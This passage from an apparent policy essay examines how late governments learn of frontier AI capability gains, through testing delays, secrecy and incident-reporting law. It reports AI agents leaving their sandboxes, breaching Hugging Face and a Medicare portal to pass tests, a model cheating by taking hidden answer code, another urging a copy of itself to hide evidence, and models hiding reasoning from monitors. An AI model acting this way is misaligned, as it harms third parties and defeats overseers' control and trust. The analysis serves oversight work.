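Keeping a model internal is expensive because companies recover development costs largely by selling access. The model's advantage also fades as competitors catch up, so a company that waits too long may have a product that its rivals already sell. Nolan cites a report that OpenAI was preparing a model that could match Mythos Preview in cybersecurity, and a security executive who said that people at Anthropic expected such abilities to become widely available in six to 18 months.

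Recent releases fit this account. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that GPT-6 Astra might have reached the company's highest category of cyber risk. OpenAI nevertheless began releasing it on 3 September, with limits on its hacking abilities. Anthropic never put Mythos Preview on general sale, but by June it had released a newer model in two configurations, Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for trusted partners (Anthropic, 2026). Customers thus had a successor within about four months of staff gaining access to Mythos Preview.

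Companies also have reasons to publicise models they aren't selling. According to Nolan, some analysts dismissed the cautious release of Mythos Preview as marketing, but even if they were right, governments learned something from it. In 2025 OpenAI publicised a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad while planning to keep the model inside the company for months more, and its announcements about Erdős's conjecture and the Navier–Stokes equations followed the same pattern. A published proof shows that a model can do at least that much, but officials can't learn from it whether the same model can break into a power station.

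Commercial pressure limits how long a particular gain stays inside a company, but it does much less to close the gap between internal and public models. A company can satisfy customers and keep its internal lead by selling a version with fewer abilities while its staff use the full one, or by releasing one model just as a better one goes into internal use.

The pressure to release models also weakens as they get better at AI research. Selling a model brings in revenue, but it gives rivals the same tool and uses computing power that could run experiments. While a model helps researchers only modestly, companies should still prefer to sell it. Stix and colleagues describe a case in which a company expands from hundreds of AI researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions, and sales revenue looks small beside what the company could do with the model itself. Companies would then have the strongest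 reasons to keep quiet about the gains that governments most need to know about.

AI developers have not clearly begun keeping powerful models to themselves instead of selling them, and both OpenAI and Anthropic were still selling such models in September 2026. But Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, has planned from the start to make only one product, a safe AI far more capable than people. Stix and colleagues infer that any model it builds along the way will very likely stay inside the company.

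## How late developers learn what their own models can do

Even a developer that reports a gain as soon as it notices is late by the recognition delay, r in the earlier formula. Companies usually learn about a gain from their own tests. In 2026 several also learned of gains when their models broke into other organisations' computers during testing.

### The wait for the next test

Companies test a model at particular points, such as before staff start to use it and before release. A gain that arrives between tests waits for the next one, unless somebody stumbles on it first. Suppose a company tests for an ability every I days, needs L days to get a result, and detects the ability in any one round with probability p. For a gain that arrives at a random moment, the average recognition delay is

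r = I × (1/p − 1/2) + L

After a model gains an ability, the average wait for the first test is half the interval between tests, and each test that misses the ability adds a whole interval. If a developer tests every 30 days and gets the results 10 days later, the average delay is 25 days when the tests never miss, 55 days when each test catches the ability half the time, and 145 days when each catches it a fifth of the time. Starting from the 145-day case, testing twice as often saves about 68 days, while raising the catch rate to a half saves 90. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that companies should worry about test quality at least as much as frequency.

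METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts one evaluation at one to two weeks or more, though the roughly 1,000 runs should in theory take about a day. The rest of the time goes on setting up access, finding the software that gets the best performance from the model, repeating runs after equipment fails, and checking suspicious successes by hand. As of May 2026, METR had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. A developer can be much quicker, as Anthropic was with its 24-hour review of Mythos Preview.

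The formula also treats each round of testing as an independent chance to catch the ability, which is probably too optimistic. A test that misses a gain because its questions are too easy will miss it next month for the same reason.

### Tests that are too easy

To measure a model's time horizon, METR needs many tasks long enough for the model to fail. The set METR (2026) introduced in January has 228 tasks, only 31 of which would take a skilled person eight hours or more. When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. A jump from 20 hours to 100 could therefore be hard to distinguish from no jump.

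Errors in the task lengths add more uncertainty. In March, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for them might cut the best models' time horizons by about 30 per cent, but could not rule out no change or a cut as large as 60 per cent.

GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that OpenAI made its flagship in July, was even harder to measure. In June, METR (2026) tested it with unusually good access, including a version without guardrails and the model's unedited chain of thought. Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same basic software. METR counts as cheating any attempt to exploit a flaw in the test or break a task's rules, and in one task Sol got hold of hidden code that described the expected answer. The result depended on how METR scored these attempts:

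- Counting them as failures, which is METR's standard method, gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours.
- Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. The upper end is more than five working years.
- Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, which is more than a year of progress at the 89-day doubling time. METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust. It concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other models on software and research tasks, based partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and partly on the long-term trend. This is a sensible way to judge an ordinary model, but an evaluator who relies on the trend will struggle to notice a sudden departure from it.

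Better access to the model would not have solved this problem, and longer tasks would solve only part of it. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. METR also saw Sol reason about the test environment. Recognising a test is not the same as deliberately failing it, but a low score is weaker evidence that an ability is missing if the model recognised the test. If a model hid an ability whenever it recognised a test, p would be close to zero, and the company could test every day without finding it.

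### Gains that come after the test

Even if a company tests a model well, its results can be out of date a month later, because a system can improve while the model inside it stays the same. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call these improvements "non-model gains". Most of them work at Google DeepMind, and the others at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute.

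A model can do more when it is given extra computing power at run time or better software. Goemans and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V3.2, which beat Gemini 3, a generally stronger model, on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. They also cite Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, which connected a language model to tools for browsing and debugging code and became the first such system to find a previously unknown security flaw. Several outside teams have since built systems that search for flaws automatically. Customers will try far more combinations of software and computing power than a developer can try before release.

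A user may also have resources the developer lacks, such as classified data or specialised equipment. Goemans and colleagues cite earlier work in which specialised data improved performance as much as a 1,000-fold increase in pre-training compute would. In such cases, a government could know more than the developer about what a model can do. If an intelligence agency combined a model with its secret files on software flaws, it would learn what the combination could do, and the developer might never find out.

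For these reasons, asking for the absolute limit of what a model can do makes little sense. Goemans and colleagues say developers increasingly ask what someone could get out of a model with a given budget and amount of time. They accept that the base model may remain the main limit on performance, and they want to supplement tests of models rather than replace them. They support their argument with examples but don't measure how much developers' tests miss, so the size of the problem remains unclear.

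### From "cannot rule out" to a finding

Because tests are inconclusive, companies often act on suspicion. Bengio and colleagues note that several developers added extra safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

GPT-6 Astra shows how long a developer can take to confirm a suspected capability. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the top level of cyber risk in its safety framework, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. OpenAI named Astra its first Critical model on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*. Unless Astra gained the ability in between, OpenAI needed at least 25 days to confirm what it already suspected.

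OpenAI's suspicion was in the news on 7 August, before the company had settled the question. The delay that mattered to officials was therefore the time OpenAI took to become suspicious. If it had waited until it was certain, officials would have remained uninformed for 25 days longer.

On 19 July, 19 days before the first statement, a different internal model from Astra's family gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's systems. OpenAI points out that this model had different post-training, so the episode doesn't prove that Astra could have done the same. It does show that a company can learn from an accident what a family of models can do before it has finished testing its next product.

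### The Hugging Face break-in

That accident came at the end of a chain of events that had begun in May. OpenAI set out the dates in a technical report on 26 August:

- **By 26 May**, some of its agents (models that carry out tasks on their own using software tools) had got onto the internet without permission. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and other agents going online against the rules.
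- **On 27 June**, a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to a cybersecurity test and advised that the test need not stop.
- **On 5 July**, after an internal service had failed, staff found that somebody had taken control of it. They shut it down and withdrew the agents' login details.
- **On 7 July**, the cybersecurity tests resumed, and the next day agents were on the internet again.
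- **From 11 to 13 July**, agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems while looking for material that would help them pass the test.
- **On 16 July**, Hugging Face announced the break-in without knowing who was behind it.
- **On 17 July**, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.
- **On 19 July**, a monitoring tool raised another alert, this time because of agents' activity inside OpenAI's own systems.
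- **On 20 July**, OpenAI connected the two investigations and told Hugging Face. It told the public the next day.

OpenAI took nine days, counting from 11 July, to learn that its own models had carried out the attack. The Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* reports that Hugging Face's reconstruction dates the start of the hacking to 9 July, which makes the delay 11 days. It would be 23 days counting from the 27 June alert and 55 days counting from the sightings in May.

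How much of the delay was in recognition depends on whose knowledge counts as the company's. Some OpenAI employees had known since May that agents were going where they should not, but in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp that agents were communicating with each other, or why it mattered. If the company knew in May, recognition was almost immediate and the next 55 days were disclosure delay, but if it knew only on 20 July, there was no disclosure delay. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the company's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

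Outsiders can't easily check this part of the story. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reviewed the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's request, but they agreed not to investigate how well the company had responded, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Their review began on 26 June according to Mission Local, or on 7 July according to Fortune (2026). Either way, it did not cover the sightings in May.

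Hugging Face detected the attack on its systems before OpenAI, whose models carried it out. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, which would put the detection at about 11 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) identified the intruder as an autonomous AI system, and the company had told law enforcement before publishing it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Some officials therefore knew within five days that an AI system had broken into an American company, but not whose it was.

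A person familiar with the matter told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that OpenAI had briefed the Trump administration before its public announcement on 21 July. Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026) reports that a White House official later confirmed a briefing for Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. If the Inquirer's source is right, the US government heard within about a day of OpenAI making the connection, and nearly all the delay came from the time OpenAI took to make it.

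OpenAI also learned about its models from the break-in. On 9 July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) had rated Sol "High" in cybersecurity, the level below Critical, and tests by UK AISI had shown that such models could sustain long hacking operations. When OpenAI (2026) disclosed the break-in, it said the incident implied that these theoretical abilities applied in the real world. The tests had therefore given some warning, but most of the damage was done by a more capable internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release and that no public rating covered.

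### The Medicare portal

The other well-documented case took much longer. On 18 June, US time, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending for an internal evaluation. After failing to get data from one Australian health website, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The portal repeatedly blocked its requests, but the agent got around the blocks and retrieved some non-public files. The Australian government says the portal held no patient records.

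Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. The agent got in on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, at an address for tip-offs from the public. OpenAI therefore took up to 54 days to recognise the breach and at least another 29 to disclose it, 83 in all. The usual figure is 84 days, as in the Tom's Hardware article *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, because it counts from the date in America.

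The government also lost some time. Services Australia checked the inbox once a day and opened the email after about 36 hours. Its staff confirmed the weakness on 15 September, five days after the email arrived, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute. OpenAI and the agency had their first technical conversation on 22 September, according to Diario TI's *Un agente de OpenAI accedió sin autorización a un portal de Medicare*, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach two days later.

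Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell the government, and he was right about the 29 days. On 28 July, before it documented this breach, OpenAI had promised to keep notifying the owners of affected services directly. But if it had sent the email on 12 August and Services Australia had reacted at the same speed, the agency would still have confirmed the problem 59 days after the break-in, and OpenAI would not have known about the breach for most of that time.

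No complaint prompted OpenAI to look sooner. The government has set up a task force to find out, among other things, why its systems did not detect the intrusion. OpenAI seems to have found the June breach only because the Hugging Face investigation led to a wider search of old records. Without the July attack, the breach might have stayed unknown for much longer.

### Other companies' breaches

Anthropic and Google have disclosed similar incidents but gave fewer dates. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* reports that Anthropic said on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests it had set up incorrectly, beginning in April. In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test in May. The Insider's Russian-language report *ИИ-агент OpenAI взломал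 портал австралийской системы здравоохранения Medicare* describes Google as at least the fourth large developer to admit such a breach in 2026, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

| Incident | Break-in | Developer knew | Victim told | Public | Break-in to developer's knowledge | Break-in to public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July by the victim, 21 July by OpenAI | 9 days | 5 days; 10 until OpenAI was named |
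| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September | Up to 54 days | 97 days |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | Unknown | Unknown | 30 July | Unknown | 91–120 days for the earliest |
| Three companies (Google) | May | Unknown | Unknown | September | Unknown | 93–152 days |

The ranges for Anthropic and Google cover every possible date within the months given. They don't show whether the companies were slow to notice or slow to disclose. Anthropic's announcement came nine days after OpenAI's, which suggests that the Hugging Face case prompted other developers to check their own records.

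Transluce, an outside research organisation, identified three more episodes from May and June in which AI agents probed websites for weaknesses, Diario TI reports. The researchers saw no evidence that the agents had broken in, and they tied only two of the episodes to OpenAI. Mission Local reports that Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the May takeover of a German website more than three months after it happened.

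### Gains that harm nobody

OpenAI had records of the Medicare breach from the day it happened, but took 54 days to learn of it because nobody had looked at them. Better monitoring could greatly shorten such delays. OpenAI had not been using the automatic review system from its products on the Hugging Face tests. When it later ran the system on some of those runs, it found that the system would have flagged many of the dangerous actions.

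If no model has used a new ability yet, there are no records of its use to search. Staff have to think of the ability, write a test for it and get the model to attempt it. The 9 and 54 days in the table are therefore poor guides to how long a harmless gain could go unnoticed, and are more likely too short than too long. They also come only from incidents that somebody eventually discovered.

Companies should be quickest to recognize the abilities they want. Developers use their models every day to write code and run experiments, so staff would probably notice within days or weeks if a new version were far better at AI research. OpenAI's mathematicians noticed their model's sudden success because they were already giving it open problems. It is harder to know how much better a model has become. Cunningham and colleagues thought that Anthropic's engineers had very likely overestimated their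 own fourfold gain. Still, a company on the verge of an intelligence explosion would probably have some idea that its research was speeding up.

Abilities that nobody is trying to use could stay unnoticed much longer. A model might become good at deceiving the staff who supervise it, or at designing a pathogen, while its developer was measuring its programming ability. No victim would exist to report the new ability, and the developer would gain nothing from looking for it except the knowledge itself. The developer might first learn of the ability when a customer found it or when a model used it.

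METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had shared internal incidents of bad behaviour by Sol, including some in which the model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. On 26 June, METR published its view that if OpenAI was catching problems like these, it would probably catch worse ones. The next day, OpenAI's staff looked into the alert about the agents and let the test continue, so catching the behaviour did not ensure that anyone understood its importance.

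METR would worry more if a future model behaved much better. Such a model might be safer, or it might have learned to avoid detection, and METR says ordinary pre-release tests cannot show which.

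## Trade secrecy and what employees may reveal

A developer that knows about a capability gain can usually keep it secret. No general law requires companies to tell governments what their products can do, and California's and New York's frontier AI laws require reports only on particular incidents and risks. How long a government waits to learn of a gain therefore depends mostly on the company's choice and on whether any employees speak.

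### How the law protects silence

American law treats information as a trade secret if it has economic value because others don't know it and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Model weights and training methods qualify easily, and unpublished test results often will. The owner can sue anyone who takes the secret or passes it on, and theft can be a crime. The company may tell officials whatever it likes, but anyone else who does so risks liability. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people who reveal a secret to a government official in confidence, but only if they do so to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, and a sudden gain in a model's hacking ability is not in itself a violation.

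Confidentiality agreements can cover more than trade secret law does, including facts that would merely embarrass the company. Employees commonly sign them when they join, and outside testers before they get access.

A company can also resist demands for information by offering its own account instead. In the litigation over TrueAllele, a DNA-matching program, a California court refused a defendant the source code in 2015, partly because patents and published articles already described the method. A New Jersey court took the opposite view in 2021, noting that the program's developer had written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies offered as proof that it worked, as Cen and colleagues recount. A frontier developer could similarly argue to a regulator that its published system cards are enough.

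California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) lets developers redact published safety documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the reasons for redactions as far as they can and keep the full text for five years. The reports they file with the state are exempt from California's public records law. New York's RAISE Act, in effect from January 2027, also allows redactions.

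These provisions keep information from the public but not from the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the filings. But the office may need outside experts to interpret a report, and they can read it only if the office shares it. The office may also pass reports to the federal government after weighing the risk to trade secrets.

### When silence is informative

Competition should make it hard for sellers to stay silent about quality. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed why this happens when sellers can prove the quality of their goods and buyers know they can. The best seller announces its quality. Buyers then assume that the silent sellers are worse, so the best of those speaks up too, and this continues until only the worst seller has nothing to gain from disclosing.

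OpenAI's announcements about mathematics fit this theory well. A proof impresses customers, experts can check it, and it gives rivals little to copy. But announcing a new way to speed up AI research can help rivals. Robert Verrecchia, an accounting researcher, showed in 1983 that when disclosure costs sellers money, some stay silent, and buyers can no longer assume the worst about them.

In his model the cost is the same for everyone, so the silent sellers are still those with the poorest news. For AI developers the cost probably rises with the gain, since rivals most want to copy the biggest advances and regulators most want to restrict them. Say that companies' true capabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and that outsiders value a silent company at the average of all the silent ones, s. Announcing a capability above 90 costs a company 70 points, and announcing anything lower is free.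 If everyone above 90 keeps quiet, along with everyone below s, then

s = (s × s/2 + 10 × 95) / (s + 10)

which gives s of about 35. Companies between 35 and 90 announce. The weakest stay silent because their news is poor, and the strongest because even a company at 100 would be left with only 30 points after announcing. Outsiders value every silent company at 35, although more than a fifth of them are above 90. The numbers are invented, but they show how a government could mistake a company with a dangerous model for one with nothing to report.

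Customers put little pressure on a company to talk about a model they can't buy. Investors might apply more, and Anthropic now has public shareholders, but a model too dangerous to sell may not be good news for them. Anthropic's shares first fell below their initial offering price on the morning Axios reported staff alarm about unreleased models, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Other news may have caused the fall.

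### The case for secrecy, and the reply

Companies have some good reasons for silence. Charnock and colleagues, who favour more disclosure, accept that details of a company's safeguards could help attackers, or even a misaligned model (one pursuing goals its developer did not intend), get past them. They also worry about races, because if a company revealed that it had moved much of its computing power to internal research, its competitors might feel forced to do the same.

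News of a capability can help others even when it doesn't explain how to reproduce the capability. For instance, the security firm AISLE ran a quick test of freely available models using the examples of flaws that Anthropic had published when it announced Mythos Preview.

Charnock and colleagues reply that most of these costs come from public disclosure, and that a company can share different amounts with different people. The public would get summaries, perhaps after a short delay, while regulators and trusted third parties would get the details through secure channels or under confidentiality agreements. Companies already do some of this. Anthropic gave METR internal documents and answered its questions for a review of the risk that Anthropic's models might sabotage the company's work. In a separate exercise, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring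 and security systems and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic could then fix them, so sharing details of the safeguards probably made them stronger.

Charnock and colleagues concede that disclosure still has one drawback for a company, which is that a regulator may not like how it uses its models. This gives the company a real reason to keep quiet, but it is a poor argument for letting it do so, since officials need the information precisely so that they can object.

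Leaks from government are a more serious problem for the reply, which assumes that regulators can keep secrets. In 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the US National Security Agency, and criminals soon built one of them into WannaCry, a program that locked computers around the world. In January 2024 hackers got into a CISA system that held security plans and vulnerability assessments from chemical plants, many of which were legally required to file them. CISA found no evidence that the hackers had copied the files, but a store of reports about frontier models would also attract hackers. Sending a report to more agencies may help the government understand it sooner, but it also gives hackers more places to steal it from.

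The harm from a leak depends on what the report contains. A statement that a model can break into well-defended networks, with the date and test results, would tell rivals that this was possible and might start a race to match it. It would not let a thief do the same, as stolen weights would, or defeat the company's safeguards, as a list of their weak points might. Information can also leak from the company itself, as Anthropic's draft announcement of Mythos Preview did. Officials could receive the statement and inspect the more sensitive material on the company's premises. This tiered disclosure seems to answer most of the case for keeping the existence and size of a gain secret, but less of the case for keeping the methods secret.

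### What SB 53 protects employees for saying

An employee can shorten the disclosure delay by telling the government what the company has not. SB 53 relies on this more than it may appear to. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the law protects some employees who tell the state about a specific and substantial danger to the public, but doesn't require companies to report one.

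Any employee is protected from retaliation for reporting a violation of the law, including a breach of SB 53 itself, such as a large developer's false public statement about catastrophic risk. Only "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, are protected for reporting a danger that breaks no law. LawAI thinks the definition could include anyone who works on information security, or only the few people who handle catastrophic risks, and that a court may have to decide. Late amendments to the bill narrowed the group it protects, according to Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The group excludes contractors and the organisations that test models for developers.

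A covered employee must have "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger is specific and substantial and results from a catastrophic risk. The employee need not be right, and LawAI considers this standard friendly to whistleblowers. The definition of catastrophic risk is much less friendly. It requires a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

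- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escapes the control of its developer or user.

Many of the gains that a government would most want to hear about fall outside the definition of catastrophic risk. An employee who feared that criminals would use a model like Mythos Preview to attack hospitals would not be describing a catastrophic risk, because people would be directing the attacks. An employee who saw only that a new model had made AI research three times faster would not be describing one either. To be confident of protection, both would have to connect the gain to something on the list and predict casualties.

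An employee may not know whether SB 53 applies to their company. The law covers developers that have used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model, and companies seldom publish how many they used. In January 2026, LawAI could name only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known to qualify, and only OpenAI as a "large" developer, a category that also requires more than $500 million in annual revenue.

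Large developers must offer an anonymous internal channel for reports, update the employee who made a report every month on their response, and update the board every quarter. Covered employees can also go straight to California's attorney general or a federal authority. The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000. Employees can also sue for damages, and the company would then carry much of the burden of proof. It is less certain what would happen after a report, because LawAI points out that the attorney general has no clear mandate to act when nobody has broken the law, and that no federal body has established authority over the risks employees might report.

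### Federal and European law

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, could remove several of these limits. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors. They could report what they reasonably believed to be a security weakness, a violation of federal law, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to the public, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Grassley tried and failed to pass the bill in the Senate by unanimous consent in late September 2026. The House version went to committee in May 2025 and, as of 26 November 2026, had not reached markup, when members amend and vote on a bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

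Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that Anthropic has sent Congress a draft bill that would protect whistleblowers but also override some state laws on risk disclosure and incident reporting. The EU's whistleblower directive protects contractors and whistleblowers' relatives as well as employees. The EU AI Act extends this protection to reports of breaches of the Act, but not to reports of capability gains that break no rule.

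### What has happened to people who spoke

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who now forecasts AI progress at the AI Futures Project, left OpenAI and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, risking nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They objected to broad confidentiality agreements and to whistleblower laws that covered only illegal conduct when the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

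A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 concerned contact with outside researchers. According to Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026), OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, after checking their personal phones and finding disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), OpenAI said the three had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that safety concerns played no part. The researchers deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company.

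Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, and that "talking to METR was my job". He believes he was actually fired for warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

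Outsiders can't tell which account is right. SB 53 would probably not protect anyone for talking to METR or Redwood, because neither is a government body or a person with authority inside the company. Korbak's internal warnings might be protected if he could show reasonable cause to believe a catastrophic danger existed. Either way, OpenAI's remaining staff have a reason to be cautious. Wang said, "raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups, and you could be next".

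Fear of this kind matters more when few people know a secret. If each of n people who know about a gain independently has a probability q of reporting it within a month, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − q)^n. With q at 0.5 per cent, the government has a 63 per cent chance of hearing about the gain within the month if 200 people know about it, and a 5 per cent chance if 10 do. If the firings halved q, the chance with 200 people would fall to 39 per cent. These values are invented, and people do not decide independently, since a colleague's dismissal or letter can make a whole team less or more willing to report.

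Some OpenAI staff raised concerns internally before the Hugging Face attack. On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas wrote to the company about two employees who had warned executives months earlier that it was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to a New York Times report that the lawmakers cited, the executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. OpenAI had answered an earlier letter from Casar on 31 August without mentioning the warnings, Constantin reports, so he had to learn of them from a newspaper.

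### The warnings of November 2026

The report that Mills published in Axios on 24 November drew on more people than any of these cases. Her sources said that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release the strongest internal models. According to the sources, the most advanced of these models sometimes hid their reasoning altogether or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some sources thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

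OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. In the replies quoted, neither company disputed that the internal models are far ahead of the public ones.

The report is mainly useful to governments because officials who read it know which two companies to question and can ask about hidden reasoning, which partly solves Kwon and Casper's circular problem. It cannot replace a briefing. Mills's article gives no test scores for the unreleased models and no dates on which they gained their abilities, so nobody can use it to calculate how long the companies have kept quiet. Two dozen sources are a small fraction of the staff of two large companies, and people who are alarmed are more likely to call a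 reporter. Anonymous sources may also be wrong or motivated by a dispute with their managers, and officials cannot question them.

According to IBTimes UK, Casar responded that the public deserved to hear directly from the employees. At a hearing, lawmakers could ask which model was involved, when, and what the results were. Employees who answered would rely on California's definitions for protection, since Congress had not yet passed its own.

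## Incident reporting deadlines and when they start to run

A developer can keep most capability gains to itself, but it has to report certain incidents to officials within days. California's SB 53 has required this since 1 January 2026, according to the policy group Center Forward (2026). New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act will add similar duties on 1 January 2027. The Illinois law closely follows the definitions and thresholds of the other two, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). In Europe, the EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the voluntary EU Code of Practice sets specific deadlines in days.

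Deadlines like these can cap the disclosure delay, d in the earlier formula. How much they shorten it depends on which events count as incidents and what starts the reporting period.

### The rules side by side

The state entries in the table are based on the texts of the laws in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, except for the Illinois penalty, which comes from a summary by the software distributor Carahsoft.

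| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Serious incident |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm |
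| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate rule |
| What starts the clock | "discovering the critical safety incident" | "a determination", or "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" | "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" | Awareness of the model's involvement |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the attorney general | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
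| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | None in the Code; under the AI Act, 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |

The 24-hour reports in the three states go to the police or another public safety body with jurisdiction, not to the office that receives ordinary reports.

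American fines are small compared with the EU's. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue could owe up to $300 million in the EU and $1 million for a missed report in California. California and New York require every frontier developer to report, but can fine only "large" ones, with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Safe Superintelligence, which plans to sell nothing until it has built its one product, could therefore be required to report but face no fine if it didn't.

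### When the clock starts

California doesn't define "discovering". A company could date its discovery of an incident from when an engineer sees something odd in a log, or from six weeks later, when its lawyers conclude that the oddity meets the legal definition of an incident.

New York's wording tries to deal with this but is ambiguous. A developer must report within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred "or" within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one has. Read literally, meeting either deadline is enough, so a company could wait for its own formal conclusion. A court would more likely apply whichever deadline comes first, since the reasonable-belief clause would otherwise have no effect. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) also treats reasonable belief as New York's standard. However, Governor Kathy Hochul's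 signing memo, reproduced in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), mentioned only the determination. Illinois avoids the ambiguity by leaving the determination out.

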